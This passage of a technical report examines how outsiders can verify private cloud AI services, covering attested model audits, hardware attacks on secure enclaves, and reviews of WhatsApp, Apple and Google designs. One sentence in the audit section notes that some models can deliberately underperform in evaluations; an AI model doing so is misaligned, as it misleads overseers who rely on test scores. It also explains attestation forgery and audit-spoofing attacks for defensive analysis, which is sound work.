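| Compressed model, 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| Compressed model, 8 cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| Uncompressed model on a GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

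Processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their reported figure of 21.7 times is for a processor without the enclave.

Most of the overhead comes from running a language model without a GPU, which Nitro Enclaves required. The researchers expect GPUs that support confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as five times. WhatsApp's predictors already use such GPUs, so the prototype's speed is a poor guide to what Meta could achieve today.

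The results cast doubt on the preparation step. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an operator could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, treating the audit as a good approximation. But the compressed model in the enclave scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the multiple-choice test than the uncompressed one, partly because the two runs allowed different amounts of text. The signed statement proves that one model came from the other, but it doesn't prove that they behave alike. The toxicity scores look closer, at 2.4% and 2.6% of 500 prompts, but those are only 12 and 13 replies, too few to show whether the models differ.

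An attested score is also only as informative as the test. Some models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, and the TEE would still sign the resulting score. The prototype's tests used their own system prompts, such as an instruction to act as a professional summariser. If an operator deployed the same weights with a different, secret prompt, the score would belong to the right model but might not describe the service people use. An auditor could fix this by testing with the production prompt and including the prompt's digest in the signed statement.

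Repeating the audit on TEEs from several manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, as with attestable builds. But in an audit, each additional TEE would hold the secret weights and questions, so a break in any one of them could expose both.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

Operators have good commercial reasons to keep weights secret, because anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for its training, and the operator can't take the copy back. Apple observed in 2024 that cloud AI providers often consider the details of their software proprietary too. The case for secrecy is weaker for the software in these systems, since Apple publishes its production images and Meta has agreed to show its binaries to researchers.

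To judge a service's privacy, users need to know what its model is instructed to put in web searches. The concern that publication would help people evade prompts and filters is a poor reason to keep those instructions secret, though it may be valid for a filter's thresholds. The operator could publish the instructions and keep the filter settings private, or let an outside auditor read everything and sign a statement about the unpublished parts.

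Unpatched flaws are a better reason to delay publication. Software suppliers sometimes tell large customers about a security flaw before announcing it, under a confidentiality agreement. If Meta installed the fix and released the new binary the same day, an attacker could compare it with the previous binary, find the flaw, and exploit it at companies that hadn't yet received the fix. So Meta holds back some artifacts until the suppliers are ready to announce the flaw, typically for up to 90 days.

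The delay is a serious drawback, though. WhatsApp's machine images expire within weeks, so an image under a 90-day embargo could enter service, process people's messages and expire before any outside researcher received it. Apple's 90-day limit allows a similar gap.

Users' devices can't enforce the release of a binary. They check that a server's software is listed in the log, but not that Apple has released the image. Apple calls its promise to publish every image "an enforceable guarantee" because devices send data only to servers running listed software, but phones would keep connecting if Apple missed its deadline. Researchers would have to notice that a digest in the log had no matching download.

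A contracted auditor, bound by the same confidentiality terms as the operator, could examine embargoed images and countersign them before phones accept them. Researchers would still get the binaries later and could check the auditor's work. The embargo would delay public inspection, but the operator would not be the only party that had examined the software in service.

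## The hardware that signs the evidence

Publishing every binary and prompt doesn't help the journalist if a server can send a false report of what it has loaded. The phone accepts an attestation report because a processor signed it with a key that should never leave the chip. Anyone who extracts that key can sign false reports without the chip.

Suppose an attacker extracts the key from one AMD processor, perhaps a second-hand one. The attacker sets up an ordinary computer with no TEE to run 5e1f, the version of the summary server that copies every message. When a phone connects, the attacker writes a report containing the measurement of 91c0, the phone's nonce and the computer's own public key, and signs it with the stolen key. The phone finds a valid signature, a genuine certificate from AMD, a fresh nonce and a measurement that appears in the public log, so it sends the messages to the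 attacker's computer.

The attacker also needs to receive the phone's traffic. In WhatsApp's case, this is hard for an outsider because requests travel encrypted to Meta's gateway, but much easier for an insider who can add a machine to the network behind the gateway.

Even if nobody steals a key, users have to trust the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology behind AMD's CVMs, lists the assumptions: that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, that the chip's firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that AMD keeps its root keys safe and issues authentic certificates. Meta treats collusion with its hardware vendors as outside its threat model.

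### What the physical attacks obtained

In 2025, researchers published several attacks that use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. Battering RAM and WireTap work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on servers with the newer DDR5.

The device used in the Battering RAM attack costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work. The attack affects AMD's SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel's SGX. On AMD machines, the researchers got the chip to attest a backdoored virtual machine as genuine, so they didn't need to steal the signing key (Keysight, 2025).

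The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack affects SGX, SEV-SNP and TDX (Intel's technology for CVMs). The researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and used them to run AI workloads on NVIDIA GPUs with no TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

| Attack | Products | Equipment | Did researchers obtain attestation keys? |
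|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel server SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Under €50 | Not needed on AMD, where the chip signed a false report |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Yes, on Intel; on AMD, they extracted other secrets |

The difference between Intel and AMD comes partly from where each keeps its keys. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's attestation keys are in main memory, so an attack that exposes protected memory can expose them too. On AMD, a separate Secure Processor signs the reports.

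*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) points out that TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel. That would stop someone who has only physical access to the server, but not the operator, who already controls the kernel.

Software updates can't fully fix these weaknesses, because both manufacturers encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext, and changing this requires new hardware. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

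### Attacks that need no screwdriver

An attacker may not need to open the server. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used only software to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Their attack requires full control of the host and its firmware storage, which an operator's staff may have.

Extracting the chip's root secret is worse than stealing one signing key because it defeats the protection that ties each key to a patch level. For the first layer of firmware, the chip hashes the root secret 255 − v times, where v is the firmware's security version. Version 20 gets the result of 235 hashes, and version 21 gets the result of 234. Firmware at version 20 can hash its value once more to get version 19's, but it can't reverse the hash to get version 21's. Someone with the root secret can compute the value for every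 version.

WhatsApp's app now compares the patch level in a report with the one in AMD's certificate. Neither this check nor a higher minimum patch level stops an attacker who has a Milan chip's root secret, because the attacker can derive the key for the latest patch level and use AMD's genuine certificate for it. Shen and Qin told AMD about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026 and have since published their code, so auditors should assume that others can repeat the attack.

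In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another software attack on AMD's processors. Tom's Hardware reports that it works every time and lets a malicious host read and change a CVM's memory and forge attestation reports. According to Shen and Qin, AMD has responded to such flaws with updates that raise the patch level, so requiring the new level protects phones unless the attacker already has the chip's root secret.

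In 2025, Hess and colleagues advised Meta to use only AMD's next generation of chips, Genoa, or later. Researchers had already extracted keys from Milan chips by disturbing their power supply, but nobody had published a similar attack on Genoa. The 2026 findings make that advice more urgent. An auditor can check whether Meta follows it, because WhatsApp's transparency reports include AMD's certificates, which identify each chip's generation.

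### Who owns the building

AMD's published threat model generally excludes physical attacks. The usual defence is that confidential computing protects a cloud company's customers from malicious software on the host, while guards and locked doors keep out people with interposers. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations for TEE.fail. However, *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that AMD has begun to exclude fewer types of attack.

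The position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company it trusts to guard the building. It is much weaker for WhatsApp's users, because Meta promises to protect their messages from Meta itself, yet it employs the guards and can tell them to let somebody in.

Tampering with thousands of servers is hard because opening them is slow and an operator would have to involve several employees, any of whom might talk. An attacker who extracts a key avoids this obstacle, because they need to tamper with only one server and can do it in a laboratory. Any number of ordinary computers can then use the key.

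Meta's own threat model includes physical attacks. Meta defends against them with memory encryption, standard data-centre security, and routing that hides who is making each request. The interposer attacks get around the memory encryption, and Meta itself runs the data-centre security.

### WhatsApp's log of chip certificates

Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's app in early 2025 and found that the app accepted a report from any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned the chip. The auditors rated this finding, TOB-WAPI-10, as high severity. Keys from compromised AMD processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates valid for seven years for those chips. In the auditors' scenario, Meta engineers download one of these keys and use it to impersonate a WhatsApp server, without using an interposer.

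Hess and colleagues recommended that the app accept only approved chips. Each AMD chip has an ID that appears in both the attestation report and AMD's certificate for the signing key. The app has to check the ID in the certificate, because a thief can write any ID in a forged report but can't change a certificate that AMD has signed.

In response, Meta now records each server's hardware identifiers when the server first joins the system, and looks for unexpected changes later. For every chip certificate it uses, Meta also publishes the digest in Cloudflare's log, under the namespace `prod.pc.vcek_cert`. Meta considers this sufficient protection, but Trail of Bits marked the finding only "partially resolved".

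The auditors' assessment seems right. Recording a chip on its first day doesn't show that nobody tampered with it before then. The log lets researchers look for chips whose keys are known to have leaked, but it can't show that somebody extracted a key in secret. Outsiders also can't tell whether a certificate in the log belongs to a server in a guarded data centre or to one on an engineer's desk.

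An auditor should also confirm that the phone itself rejects any chip whose certificate isn't in the log. If this check ran only in the software in Meta's CVMs, an impostor could avoid it by not running that software.

Hess and colleagues proposed supplementing the log with physical evidence. Outside reviewers would inspect new hardware when it arrives, and security staff would lock each server in an enclosure with numbered, tamper-evident seals. The server would hold its authorisation key only in memory, and if anyone opened the enclosure, a switch would cut the power and erase the key. Meta says it plans "cryptographically verifiable host attestation" in future designs.

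Sakurai's TEE Anchor provides part of this. The organisation that manages a server signs a certificate containing the chip's ID, and the verifier compares that ID with the one in the manufacturer's evidence. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. On AMD machines, Sakurai takes the ID from the attestation report. This is safe against a stolen key only if the verifier also compares the ID with the one in AMD's certificate.

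AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key that identifies the company instead of the chip. Sakurai considers this a defence against physical attacks because an outsider's chip wouldn't have the company's key. Hess and colleagues advise Meta against using it because an insider could extract the shared key from one compromised chip, and that chip would never appear in a public log. Separate keys for each chip are the better choice for WhatsApp, where insiders are the main concern.

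All these methods prove who manages a machine, which helps if the manager is honest. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, goes further by keeping a shared, append-only registry of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person, and adding it to the registry requires a majority vote. Sakurai criticises the cost of this process, but it gives users testimony from outside the operator that the chip is where the operator says it is, which the operator's own certificate can't provide.

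### Keeping the victim away from the compromised machine

An attacker who compromises one server still has to steer the journalist's request to that server. WhatsApp makes this difficult by using Fastly's relay and anonymous credentials to hide who is making the request while the system chooses a server.

If an insider has compromised one of 1,000 servers and the system chooses among them at random, a journalist who makes 50 requests has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) of reaching the compromised server at least once. The insider would also receive about one in every thousand requests from everyone else, which increases the risk that somebody notices.

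This protection depends on servers being chosen at random and few of them being compromised. Meta's load balancer chooses servers by region, cluster and load. An operator with a stolen key could add hundreds of impostor servers, or send all traffic to them. Anonymous routing wouldn't prevent that, because an operator attacking everyone wouldn't need to identify the journalist.

Trail of Bits also found that Meta could still target users by geographic region. The auditors rated this finding informational, and Meta had not resolved it by August 2025. Meta replied that such attacks would be difficult once the service had steady traffic, but that is less reassuring for someone in a region with few users.

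Transparency reports could help expose a stolen key in heavy use. If the certificates in volunteers' reports showed one chip handling more requests at once than any single server could, researchers would have good evidence that several machines were sharing its key. But they would need many reports.

### Apple's ledger and its two roots of trust

Apple moved into Google's data centres in June 2026, so software that Apple writes now runs in buildings that Google owns. The machines combine Intel processors using TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. The TEE.fail attack works against the Intel processors and the NVIDIA GPUs.

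One of the two defences Apple describes is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, which anyone with access can verify cryptographically. A key stolen from a chip Apple has never enrolled should be useless, provided users' devices or other PCC servers check the ledger before trusting a machine.

Apple also requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware and key on which a chain of attestation depends. Someone who steals an Intel key, for example, must also defeat the other vendor's chip or obtain its key to forge the evidence.

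How much this helps depends on which vendors Apple combines, and its announcement doesn't specify them. Intel's root and Google's Titan are independent of each other, but Google makes Titan and would have physical access to both. An outside thief would have to get past both roots, while Google might only have to get past Intel's. Google's control of Titan would matter less if Apple paired Intel with NVIDIA, although TEE.fail showed that an Intel key can undermine NVIDIA's protections too.

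Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. Its rules on published software and restricted access cover the host's firmware and operating system as well as the CVM. It also keeps attested keys in a separate CVM that receives no outside input. Apple planned to phase in these protections, so an auditor needs to establish which ones were active on the date in question.

### What an audit of controls adds

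Apple pays the accounting firm EY (Ernst & Young) to examine how it decides which servers in its own fleet may join PCC. The result is a SOC 3 report, a standard type of auditor's opinion on the procedures ("controls") a company uses to prevent or detect mistakes and misconduct. The report dated 25 June 2026 covers the year to 30 April.

Apple approves servers in what it calls ceremonies, each of which may cover thousands of machines. Software checks that each server contains genuine Apple chips, that its custody records are in order, and that its measurements match the public log. Each server must pass five checks before an offline system issues its certificate, and people from three Apple teams must take part. EY concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that Apple had met its commitments.

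Phones can't check most of this themselves. If members of all three teams conspired to certify a modified server, its certificate would be genuine and every signature check would succeed. An auditor who inspected the custody records or repeated the teams' checks might discover the problem.

But the auditor might also miss it. An audit depends on the auditor's judgement and on which procedures they test, whereas a signature check runs on every connection and gives everybody the same answer. EY itself warns that controls can miss problems and become inadequate later.

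Some PCC servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not examine physical security there. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. EY's report also does not describe any machines in Google's data centres, which Apple announced after the audit period ended. EY's opinion therefore leaves out some of the physical security most relevant to interposers.

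EY wrote the report for Apple, members of Apple's security research device programme and Apple's business customers. Other people may read it only if they agree not to rely on it, which is a serious limitation for a service used mostly by the public.

### When the operator makes the chip

AMD and NVIDIA make the chips that sign WhatsApp's evidence, which gives it one clear advantage. Meta can't forge a report without a stolen key, a hardware flaw or a manufacturer's help. Google's Private AI Compute runs its models on TPUs, AI accelerators that Google designs itself, so no separate vendor vouches for those chips.

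Suppose a TPU server sends a signed statement that it loaded binary 91c0. Google designed the accelerator, wrote the software, controls the signing keys and owns the building. The signature can still expose a rogue administrator who loads 5e1f instead, as long as that person can't use the keys or alter the hardware. But if Google as a company wanted to deceive users, the signature would offer no assurance beyond Google's own word. NCC Group also recognised this limit in its review.

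Apple's original PCC servers have the same weakness, since Apple designs their chips. EY's audit partly compensates by bringing outsiders into the approval process, but EY examines how Apple handles finished servers and gives no opinion on whether the chip's design contains a backdoor.

Using an operator's own chips does have a security benefit. Anyone can buy an AMD server and spend months extracting its key, but TPU and PCC servers are much harder to get. This also keeps independent researchers from testing the hardware, so the absence of published attacks on TPUs is only weak evidence that they are secure.

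Google could reduce the problem by adding a second root of trust from another company, as Apple does on Google's machines. The outside chip would have to measure the TPU server's software directly, because signing a measurement supplied by Google's own chip would not show that the measurement was correct.

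## An audit of the whole chain: the 2025 review of Google's Private AI Compute

When Google launched Private AI Compute on 11 November 2025, Yagnik promised that not even Google could read the data. In a review published the same day, NCC Group found strong protection against individual Google employees, but concluded that Google as a company could still reach users' data if it decided to.

### What the consultants examined

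Google commissioned the review. NCC Group divided its 100 person-days of work like this:

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Architecture of the whole system | 21 |
| Oak's library for encrypted sessions, and attestation between the servers | 20 |
| Frontend server, relay that hides users' addresses, transparency log, crash dumps and administrators' access, limits on outgoing connections | 44 |
| Writing and checking the public report | 15 |

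NCC Group's consultants mostly read documents, code and configuration files. They recommended that Google follow up with dynamic testing, which means running the system and trying to make its protections fail. Trail of Bits had done this with WhatsApp's images and found flaws that reading the code could have missed.

The review didn't cover the AMD-based platform that runs Google's confidential virtual machines, or the phone apps that use the service. It also assumed that ALTS, Google's protocol for encrypting traffic between its own servers, was secure.

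The review left out the apps, which was a significant gap. When NCC Group reviewed WhatsApp's app earlier in 2025, it found that the app ignored the dates on transparency proofs and accepted servers that sent no proof. Examining the servers would not have revealed either flaw. Google's apps might have similar flaws, and this review couldn't have found them.

The public report summarises longer private ones. It lists 11 findings and rates three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. All 11 have the status "Reported", so the report doesn't confirm a fix for any of them. The ratings are slightly inconsistent, because the executive summary describes the risk of denial-of-service attacks on Oak's session library as low, while the table of findings rates both relevant flaws as medium.

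NCC Group recorded the problems it found with the transparency log as "observations", which have no risk ratings, and not among its 11 findings. Someone who read only the table of findings would therefore miss the part of the review that matters most to outside auditors.

### Who checks the server

A request to Private AI Compute passes through an outside relay to a frontend server. The frontend sends it to a group of servers that choose a TPU machine to run the model. The answer returns through safety modules, which check it against Google's policies. All of these servers except the TPU machines run in TEEs on ordinary processors.

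WhatsApp's app examines AMD's attestation report itself. In Google's design, as NCC Group describes it, the phone relies on a chain of internal Google services to do this:

1. The phone has a built-in public key for the frontend. The matching private key stays in Keystore, an internal service that holds keys and uses them on behalf of other programs.
2. When a frontend server starts, it sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the service that controls every task on Google's network.
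3. Borg Prime checks that the server is a genuine TEE running the right software. If so, it signs a token authorising the server.
4. The server shows the token to Keystore, which then uses the private key on the server's behalf.
5. The phone confirms that the server has the use of the private key, and sends the request.

Keystore doesn't check the signature on the attestation report, and neither does the phone. Both depend on Borg Prime's decision.

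The other servers work similarly, but without Keystore. Each one generates its own key pair when it starts and gets a token from Borg Prime for the public key. Two servers exchange data only if both have valid tokens. The tokens expire, so the servers also need the correct time, which they get from another Google service. A Google certification authority gives them the root key for checking tokens.

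### A rogue administrator and a rogue company

Suppose the genuine frontend is binary 91c0, and an administrator wants to replace it with 5e1f, which copies every message. The administrator can start 5e1f on a machine, but its measurement will be wrong, so Borg Prime won't issue a token. Keystore won't use the private key without a token, so 5e1f can't decrypt anything phones send.

The administrator could try to read the messages from a server running 91c0 instead, but the TEE's memory encryption prevents this, even for someone who controls the hypervisor. Stealing the private key would require breaking into Keystore. Google manages Keystore, Borg Prime and the TPU hardware under separate procedures, each intended to stop any one employee from compromising that component. NCC Group concluded that this gives users "a high level of protection from malicious insiders".

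Google as a company doesn't face these obstacles, because it can change what Borg Prime accepts. If Borg Prime issued a token to 5e1f, Keystore would let 5e1f use the private key, and the phone's check would succeed as it does for 91c0. NCC Group describes this attack and says user data is safe from outsiders and unexpected processing "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

NCC Group considers this power unavoidable. A model has to process readable data on some hardware, and whoever designs that hardware could add a hidden way to copy the data. In theory, there are two alternatives: fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and multi-party computation, which splits the work among several companies so that none sees the data. Both can handle simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model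 takes millions to billions of times more computation. The consultants knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt.

This argument is convincing about the hardware, but less so about Borg Prime. To put a hidden channel in a TPU, Google would have to design and manufacture altered chips, which would take a long time and involve many people, but it could authorise 5e1f just by changing the behaviour of one internal service.

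Google could also make the second attack much easier to detect by having phones check the frontend's attestation themselves and accept only binaries in a public log. To swap the frontend's software, Google would then have to log 5e1f, which would leave evidence outside the company, or defeat AMD's hardware as well. Google could still build a rigged TPU.

### Hiding who sent the request

If Google did authorise 5e1f, the only remaining protection against an attack on one particular user would be the system that hides who sent each request. It relies on tokens that Google signs without seeing them:

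1. The phone proves to an issuing server that it is a genuine device, using a certificate chain that starts with a key from the phone's manufacturer.
2. The phone creates a token and blinds it, which means disguising it mathematically.
3. The issuing server checks that the phone hasn't made too many requests, and signs the blinded token.
4. The phone removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on a token that the issuing server has never seen.
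5. The phone presents the token to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which forwards the encrypted request without the phone's internet address.

The relay has the phone's address but can't read the request. Google's servers can read the request but can't identify the phone it came from. The issuing server can identify the phones that asked for tokens, but it can't match a token to a later request.

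Google's technical brief states that this makes it "computationally infeasible" to single out one user's data. This claim is too strong, because an attacker may be able to match requests by their timing, which requires very little computation. For example, if only one phone gets a token at three in the morning and only one request arrives a second later, both probably came from the same person. Someone who regularly uploads very large documents may also be recognisable.

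NCC Group rated the timing attack as medium risk and considered it the most prominent threat to users' privacy. A single insider might be able to carry it out, and it would be hard to detect. Google replied that the risk was theoretical, since a service with many users produces too much traffic for such matching to work well. This defence improves as the service grows but helps less during quiet periods.

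Google could also identify users by working with Cloudflare or Fastly. NCC Group rated this as informational because it would break the relay companies' contracts with Google and damage the reputation of everyone involved. NCC Group thought this was most likely to happen through a court order.

### What Google's brief says about attestation

Google's technical brief from November 2025 says the phone and the frontend establish "mutual attestation of auditable binaries". This phrase could suggest that the phone compares the server's measurement with a published value, as WhatsApp's app does, which would be a stronger check on the server.

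A later passage in the brief, however, matches NCC Group's account. Google gives a secret key to servers that pass attestation, and phones communicate only with servers that can prove they have it. The brief calls this attestation "internal-facing" and says that Google checks it against "internal reference values". An outsider therefore can't repeat the comparison, even with a copy of the server's attestation report. The attestation also depends on factory-installed keys tied to Titan, Google's own security chip.

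The frontend also checks evidence from the phone, including the state of the device and whether the app is genuine. NCC Group found weaknesses in how Google validated the certificates behind this evidence and rated them as low risk. Even so, this evidence describes the phone's software directly, whereas the phone can confirm only that Google has approved the server.

Oak's session library can support direct attestation by both sides, and NCC Group found a fragile function in the code that ties attestation to a connection. The function goes through a list of attestation results and checks the connection for each result marked as successful. It reports success if every check passes, but it also reports success if the list contains no successful results, because there is nothing to check.

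NCC Group said this shouldn't happen in normal use, although a bug elsewhere could trigger it. It recommended that the function fail if it has checked nothing.

The library also didn't record and verify a complete transcript of the messages that set up a connection. NCC Group rated this as low risk but didn't determine whether anyone could exploit it, and Google was working on a fix. Trail of Bits has recommended tying attestation to such a transcript so that an attacker can't alter part of the exchange unnoticed.

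### Watching Google's screen

The consultants often had to rely on Google to show them the system. For example, Google said it had switched off crash dumps for the three programs that handle users' data. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory that the operating system can save when the program crashes, so that engineers can study it. On the summary server, that copy would contain people's messages.

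NCC Group didn't have permission to check this directly. Instead, Google shared a screen, deliberately crashed each program and showed that no dump appeared. This was better evidence than a written assurance, but the consultants had to trust the internal tools they were watching. They also couldn't confirm that only those three programs handle users' data.

The crash tool still displayed the programs' error messages, which could contain private text if a programmer had made a mistake. Google replied that its systems mark any processing that involves user data and remove everything from the resulting log messages except fixed text that programmers wrote. It said it couldn't rule out bugs in this process but had automated tests to catch them.

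The consultants also reviewed a list of more than 370 internal services that the three programs were allowed to contact, looking for any that might receive private data. The review was quick, and they had little background information. Some links to service descriptions led to nothing, and when a link led to several possible matches, the consultants picked the most likely one. They found few obvious problems.

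Google acknowledged that a malicious program could ignore these restrictions. The restrictions reduce the risk that a legitimate program will accidentally send data to the wrong place. Protection against a malicious program depends on knowing which binary is running.

### From an endorsement back to source code

Google gave NCC Group a document called "Tracing back endorsements to source code". It described the method Google used to check where its own binaries came from. The method was still changing at the time. An auditor following it would choose a software package, find its keyset, list the endorsements, check their signatures, look them up in Rekor, and then obtain the source code and binary. NCC Group's consultants found something missing or unclear at almost every stage.

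The first problem was that NCC Group couldn't easily tell whether some binaries also used separate configuration packages that the log didn't track. Such packages might contain settings that affect security. In WhatsApp's early system, an attacker could use an unlogged settings file to take over a machine whose measurement was correct. NCC Group recommended that Google log configuration packages too.

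The auditor then needed the hash that identifies the package's keyset. The way to compute it was ambiguous, and Google also hadn't settled where auditors should get a trustworthy copy.

With the hash, the auditor could list the endorsements using a tool from Project Oak called `endorscope`. Without the part that builds the tool, the command looks like this:

```
endorscope list --fbucket=14633 --ibucket=29702
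    --endorser-keyset-hash="sha2-256:6117df92…"
```

The tool uses all three values to build the web addresses it downloads files from. The version NCC Group tested didn't check whether the values made sense, and it printed whatever it received back to the screen.

An attacker could use this to fake a successful audit. Suppose the attacker alters a web page that lists the keyset hash, adding a line break and a message that an endorsement is valid after the hash. When an auditor copies this text into the tool, the tool prints the message on its own line, where it looks like the tool's verdict. NCC Group built a rough demonstration that made the terminal display a fake identifier as valid.

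A program running the tool automatically could also have missed the problem, because `endorscope` returned an exit code of zero, which normally means success, even for the malicious input. Rekor's own search tool rejected similar input, displayed the hidden line break as visible characters, and returned an error.

NCC Group recommended that `endorscope` validate its input, stop repeating invalid input, and return an error code. Google later said it had made all three changes. The consultants hadn't examined how the tool handles the files it downloads, and suggested that a future review could do so.

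The next steps are checking signatures and claims. As described earlier, Google's document didn't explain which signing keys to trust, and its example listed no required claims.

The example also turned off the Rekor check with the `Skip` setting, so it would have accepted an endorsement that Google had signed but never logged. This defeats the main purpose of a log.

Auditors presumably had to check Rekor by hand, using a section of the document titled "Static check: All Rekor log entries are represented in GCS" (Google Cloud Storage). Judging by its title, this check looks for each Rekor entry in Google's storage, which would reveal an endorsement that Google had logged but left out of its own list. To find an endorsement that Google never logged, an auditor has to start with the endorsement and look for it in Rekor.

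### An audit that needs Google's permission

The last stage, finding the source code and binary, depended on Google's internal systems. For example, auditors had to request information about a package through Stubby, which Google's programs use to communicate with one another. NCC Group concluded that "only Google, and external auditors granted access by Google, can verify" whether anyone had compromised the system's components.

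For outside auditors, this is the review's most important result. A transparency log is supposed to let people check on the operator without its cooperation, but here Google could decide who checked, when, and what they saw. A researcher who suspected Google of running 5e1f would have had to ask Google for an account before investigating.

NCC Group expected that even auditors with access would need some trial and error if they were new to Google's tools, which would slow them down. It recommended a single tool that would let an auditor trace a package to its source code, binary, keyset and endorsements. It also suggested regular automatic spot checks to show that Google's Private AI Compute team had endorsed the binaries in service.

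Some smaller AI services already let anyone carry out this kind of audit. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes volunteers who work from published source code and attestation evidence. The company teemoon has published reviews of every software image that the AI provider NEAR AI has used since July 2026. In August, teemoon warned that some control functions in NEAR AI's model server didn't require a password.

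In early November, an attacker used one of those functions to run malicious code. The reviews had missed both the function's ability to run code and the flaw in another program that let the attacker reach it. Public access doesn't guarantee a good audit, but teemoon published its warning more than two months before the attack and didn't need NEAR AI's permission to do so.

### Google's ledger and its plans

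Google addressed the problem of access mainly by publishing a ledger of digests of the binaries that Private AI Compute runs. Google said it adds each application binary's digest before that binary handles any traffic. Pixel owners can also check their phone's network logs to see when the phone has used the service.

The ledger lets outsiders notice new releases, but they can't use it to confirm that Google follows its own rule. In the design that NCC Group reviewed, the phone checks for the right key, not for a digest in the ledger. A server running an unlisted binary would look the same to the phone as long as Borg Prime had authorised it. The phone's network logs show that it contacted the service, but not what software answered.

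In later releases, Google planned to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server, and confirm that Google had endorsed every binary for this purpose. It also promised to undergo more outside audits, make more code and binaries available for inspection, and extend its bug bounty programme to cover Private AI Compute specifically.

Inspecting the attestation evidence would make the biggest difference. NCC Group thought this would probably make even a secret arrangement between Google and a relay company detectable. Inspecting the binaries matters nearly as much, since no one can tell what a program does from its digest alone.

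### What had arrived by late 2026

Google DeepMind published *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* on 23 September 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google had by then revised its technical brief, released the results of an independent audit, and published a tamper-proof record of the software its servers run. It had also invited privacy experts to examine the design and its verification methods.

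The public record is the clearest progress, though it builds on the ledger Google already had at launch. Pogorelec doesn't say whether the audit was new, so it may not be the further review Google had promised.

Phones did not yet check the server's software themselves. Pogorelec reports that devices "will be able to verify" that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send personal data. They might do this by comparing the server's attestation with the public record, which would remove much of their dependence on Borg Prime. But the check might still rely on Google's internal services to decide which software is authentic.

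There is less evidence of progress on the other promises. Pogorelec doesn't mention any newly released binaries, an extended bounty programme, or outside experts inspecting attestation evidence. An undated essay, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, notes that Google hadn't published any source code for the service, although the service uses Project Oak's public code.

Google plans to add permanent memory to Private AI Compute, which makes these checks more urgent. An assistant could then, for example, continue on a laptop a conversation that began on a phone. Until now, the system has erased all context at the end of each task, so an attacker who took over a server could see only the requests that the server handled during the attack.

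The memory will be in encrypted storage, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. To use the memory, a device will open an encrypted channel to a TEE, which will temporarily decrypt the memory, process the request, save anything new and encrypt it all again. The device must be able to tell which software the TEE is running before it unlocks the memory, because a single request to a TEE running malicious software could expose information that has built up over months.

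### A proposed scale for transparency

Google has also proposed a standard format for companies to describe how well outsiders can check their systems. Four of its employees submitted the first version to the IETF in October 2025, shortly before Private AI Compute launched. In their slides for an IETF meeting, *A standard for transparency and falsifiability for privacy and security infrastructure*, they describe the aim as a move from "trust us" to "verify us".

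The current version is from September 2026. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, define five levels:

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The binary's digest is in a public transparency log that witnesses can check |
| 2 | As Level 1, and outsiders can run the binary in a test environment |
| 3 | The complete source code for the released binary is public |
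| 4 | As Level 3, and the build is reproducible and has signed provenance |
| 5 | A computer-checked mathematical proof covers the protocol or the software |

A company would rate each protection in each part of its system and link to the evidence. The whole system would get the lowest of these ratings. This is a good rule, because one secret component can undo the openness of all the others. If the frontend were at Level 4 and the model server at Level 1, the service would be at Level 1.

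A service that publishes only digests could reach Level 1 at most. Private AI Compute as Google launched it would be at Level 1, provided its ledger met the requirements for a log. The images that researchers can run in Apple's research environment would be at about Level 2.

Level 5, the top of the scale, doesn't explicitly require any evidence from the levels below it, whereas Level 4 includes the evidence for Level 3. A company could prove that its encryption protocol is sound, keep the program that uses it secret, and claim the highest level for that protection. The format has a field for whether a proof covers the protocol or the actual software, but it is optional. Laurie and colleagues could fix this weakness by making Level 5 include Level 4.

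The companies rate themselves, so the scale also depends on outside evaluators to check the evidence. The draft treats both the company that runs a service and the company that develops it as untrusted. Google plays both roles in Private AI Compute, where phones had to trust its internal services to approve each server. The 2025 design was therefore still far from meeting the standard proposed by Google's own employees.

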